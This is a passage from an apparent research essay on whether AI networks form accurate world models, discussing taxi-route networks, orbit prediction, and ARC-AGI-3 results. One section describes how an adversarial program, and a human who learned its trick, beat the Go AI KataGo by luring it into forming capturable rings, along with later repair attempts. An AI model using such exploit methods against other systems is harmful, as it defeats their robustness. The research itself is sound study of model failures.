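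Other studies found that planning grows with model size but remains limited. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some Qwen-3 models represent a coming word such as "accountant" and therefore write "an" before it, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models tested, and more after models were trained to follow instructions.

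A planned rhyme is part of the model's own output, so none of this shows that the models are right about the world. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests separately whether a model builds a representation of a small world it has to infer from its prompt and whether it uses that representation to make predictions. It finds that a few worked examples can lead the model to use the representation.

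Researchers can also ask a language model to predict what an action will do. In *From Word to World* (2025), three examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 57% to 73% when predicting the next state of a text-based science world. In a simulated online shop, where the results of actions are more open-ended, the accuracy of models given examples levelled off in the mid-50s. These tests directly measure how accurately a model predicts outcomes, but they don't show what inside the model produces the predictions.

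### Does altering the activity assume the answer?

Richens and colleagues object that testing for a model by intervention risks circular reasoning. The test requires a network to adapt its behaviour correctly when someone alters the world it represents. Richens and Everitt had proved that an agent able to adapt well to enough changes must have a causal model, so assuming that the network will adapt in this way is close to assuming that it has such a model.

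The objection would succeed if researchers assumed the adaptation, but these experiments measure it. The edits at the line break, for example, failed in two of the three language models. Researchers may still blame each failure on a clumsy edit and keep trying new ones until the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues partly avoided this by adjusting each edit until the probe's output matched the new board, without looking at the network's moves, though the results they highlight come from the starting layer that worked best.

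Editing also can't show by itself that a model is accurate. Suppose a robot's network represents the lever as working 90% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. If we change the 90% to 20% and the robot switches to the side passage, we learn that it uses the number, but not that 90% was wrong. To find the error, we have to read the original number and compare it with how often the lever works.

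## Successful systems whose models proved wrong

People can detect an error like the 90% lever only if they know the true rate and check. Researchers have done such checks on networks that give directions in Manhattan, networks that predict planetary orbits, and programs that play Go better than any human. All of these systems had already done very well at their tasks, but the checks found serious mistakes in each, though one mistake turned out to be of a different kind than it first seemed.

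### Taxi routes through impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the start and end points of New York taxi rides to generate routes through Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, north-east, east". They then trained neural networks of the kind used in language models to predict the next direction, without giving them a map. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third from 91 million random walks.

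The networks then had to produce routes between starts and destinations that had not appeared together in training, and between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, so it seemed to have learned the city's layout well.

To test this, the researchers forced detours. At each turn, they sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from the new position. They made sure it could still reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes.

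| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes used in training had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour. The first network completed 69%, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail, whereas a driver with an accurate map would have found another way.

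The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied, using real streets wherever the routes allowed. Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Random errors don't seem to explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

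Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network has a good map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. For 89% of legal moves, a probe could also identify the intersection the move would lead to. In 200 cases, they edited the activity to "move" the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the right final move from the new position 93% of the time, and never did so without the edit.

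This network made mistakes because it failed to track the taxi's position on the map. Its representations of different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true position, and anyone drawing a map from its routes has to add a street that doesn't exist. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of situations in training but 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

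The two networks trained on shortest routes are better examples of success with a poor map. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections passed the same test of 90% accuracy. (Vafa and colleagues' own probe had identified the taxi's position in 91% of examples from the first of these networks, but it used a different method and did not require high accuracy at each intersection.)

So the map implied by a network's choices can be much worse than the map inside it. A method that uses only the agent's choices, like that of Richens and colleagues, cannot distinguish a bad map from a good one that the agent uses incorrectly.

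### Orbits without gravity

According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Decades before Newton, Johannes Kepler could already predict the orbits of planets very accurately, because he had found that they are ellipses. But his ellipses didn't explain why planets move as they do, and they said nothing about other kinds of motion.

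In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits applies Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions for systems outside the training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that every planet stays where it is.

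The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet instead of its position. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. For five different samples of systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance.

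A simple method that received the same examples of forces, along with the true masses, relative positions and velocities, led the program to Newton's law all five times, so the examples did not cause the failure.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, but the codes did not show which intervals were next to each other. The network learned the order of the intervals only roughly, so it could not reliably calculate the distances it would need for Newton's law.

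Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. But a network given the last 100 positions still encoded the shape of Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly in its activity, and Newton's force only roughly. A network given only the last two positions encoded the force better than the ellipse.

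A formula from mechanics makes this result plausible. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. In these simulations, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 and each time step is 0.2, so gravity shifts the next position by 0.04. A network that sees only two positions can predict the next one well by calculating the force and using it to find this shift.

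The network that was given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So anyone who chose between the networks by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less accurately. Kepler's ellipses describe these orbits correctly, but if a second star passed close by, they would fail and Newton's law would still apply.

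Liu and colleagues' remedy probably wouldn't work in Vafa and colleagues' original experiment without changes. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, but the masses in the original experiment varied, and two positions of a planet are not enough to work out the mass of its star.

### Weak opponents that beat the best Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

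Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play at a level above the best professionals. Human amateurs can nevertheless beat the new program. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the new program then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

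A Go expert on the team learned the trick from records of these games. Playing without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's programmers gave it the rules, so it correctly predicts what a single move does, but it misjudges what a long series of moves will lead to, namely whether a ring of stones will survive. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, even though looking further ahead should help with this kind of error. Like MuZero's search, KataGo's concentrates on moves its network already rates highly, so it can easily miss a danger that the network underrates.

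KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for some larger groups. A local rule could fail for a ring in the same way as a program that counts a group's stones by moving from each stone to the next. The program works for a row, which has an end, but never stops counting in a ring. KataGo's actual error may take a different form.

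From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the flaw by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after more training it was winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further repairs. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded after each repair, and how much searching the defending program did for each move.

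| Repair | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker beat KataGo in 81% of games at 512 search steps per move but in only 4% at 4,096. But the program seems to have learned how to resist particular attacks rather than how to judge rings in general. The rings in successive attacks differed mainly in size and in the stones inside them, and a human player would find them all about equally easy to handle.

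Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from learning through self-play, since it persisted after a change of network. This is plausible, because a program that wrongly rates rings as safe will also tend not to attack them, so neither side exposes the mistake in self-play.

### Why success did not reveal the errors

In all three cases, the original tests of success rarely or never included situations where the false model would have led to a different result from the true one. If such situations make up a share d of a test, a false model can lower the system's score by at most d. For example, a system that loses track of where it is in 0.1% of situations can still get the other 99.9% right.

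A program can score almost perfectly on a test of legal moves without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 paper with a version of the game Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so if each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

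A wrong model can pass even a new test if the test doesn't depend on what the model gets wrong. The orbit network did well on solar systems that weren't in its training data, but predicting their orbits doesn't require knowing the force. A different kind of test revealed its error. Laudan's false theories likewise kept succeeding at tasks that didn't depend on their errors, and a value-equivalent model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the values it is used to calculate.

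Running more tests of the same kind is a poor way to find such errors. If a dangerous ring turned up in one ordinary game in a million, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in a million games, but an opponent who knows about rings can try to create one in every game. People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its flaws before they did.

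### Were the networks too small, and are people any better?

The networks' small size by today's standards wasn't the main problem in Manhattan, though it is a reason not to draw conclusions about all AI systems, as is the fact that they learned only from routes or orbits. The random-walk network and the one trained on routes with altered distances had the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, but the first had a good map and the second a poor one. Someone who takes only the shortest route sees little of what happens after a wrong turn, while a random walk is full of wrong turns. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a much narrower network on random walks. It completed 77.5% of routes in their hardest detour test, compared with 63.1% for the larger network, but it did not clearly have the better map, since their edits to its map were slightly less effective.

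Models trained much more broadly made similar mistakes. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But two different sets of clues can leave the same seatings possible, so anything that can be true after one set can be true after the other. GPT-4 scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated such sets alike.

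Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system, the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its star, so one example is enough to work out the rest. Most of the models' answers were still poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so they failed to identify where it applied.

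Another reply is that people's mental maps are distorted too. Reno is west of San Diego, but many people think it is east because Nevada is east of California. They still drive to Reno successfully, so a distorted map can be useful. Drivers can also look at street signs, whereas the taxi networks had only a list of past moves. A blindfolded person giving directions from such a list might also get lost after a few detours.

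This makes the odd streets weaker evidence of an inaccurate model. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the network that usually failed after a single detour, or from Go, where amateurs easily handle the rings that defeat KataGo.

### What newer models can do

Beckmann et al. and Liu et al. both studied small networks. Their results help explain the older failures but don't show whether current models fail in the same ways. Most evidence about current models comes from other tests, and much of it is impressive.

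ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, then reach the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. On each level, a model that finishes gets a score of

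(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 100%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed ten therefore scores only 1%, which makes it hard to do well by trial and error alone.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly, and they depended heavily on how much of its own reasoning a model could keep between actions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up in July discarded that reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's preserved it. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described a standard set-up that let models carry notes forward.

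| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Set-up for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model, was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though users complained of failures elsewhere. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra had used about half as many actions as people. Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a program that can run offline.

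These results are much better evidence of an accurate model of the world than a high score on a familiar task. In March, the AI system Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built it a special aid, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. GPT-6.2 Astra had to learn how each game works while playing it, and in few actions, so it must have been right about what its actions would do in new conditions. The gap between the two set-ups seems to come largely from memory, since a system that loses its conclusions about the rules has to work them out again.

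A player can finish a game without learning rules it never has to use. Suppose touching a red tile ends the game, but the shortest path avoids them. A player who wrongly thinks red tiles are harmless can still get a perfect score by taking that path. The games are also small, closed worlds, and ARC Prize itself cautions that solving them doesn't prove general intelligence.

A high score on single tries also doesn't show how consistently a model is right. A model might answer 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but get only 86% right every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

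This drop could have two causes. One is random error. A model with a 3% chance of error on any question will answer the same question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time, even if its model of the world is accurate. The other is that the model always answers the original question correctly but always gets a variant wrong, as the taxi network was right until it had to handle a detour. Only the second pattern suggests that its model of the world is false. Checking whether failures are random or recur on the same variants would distinguish the two.
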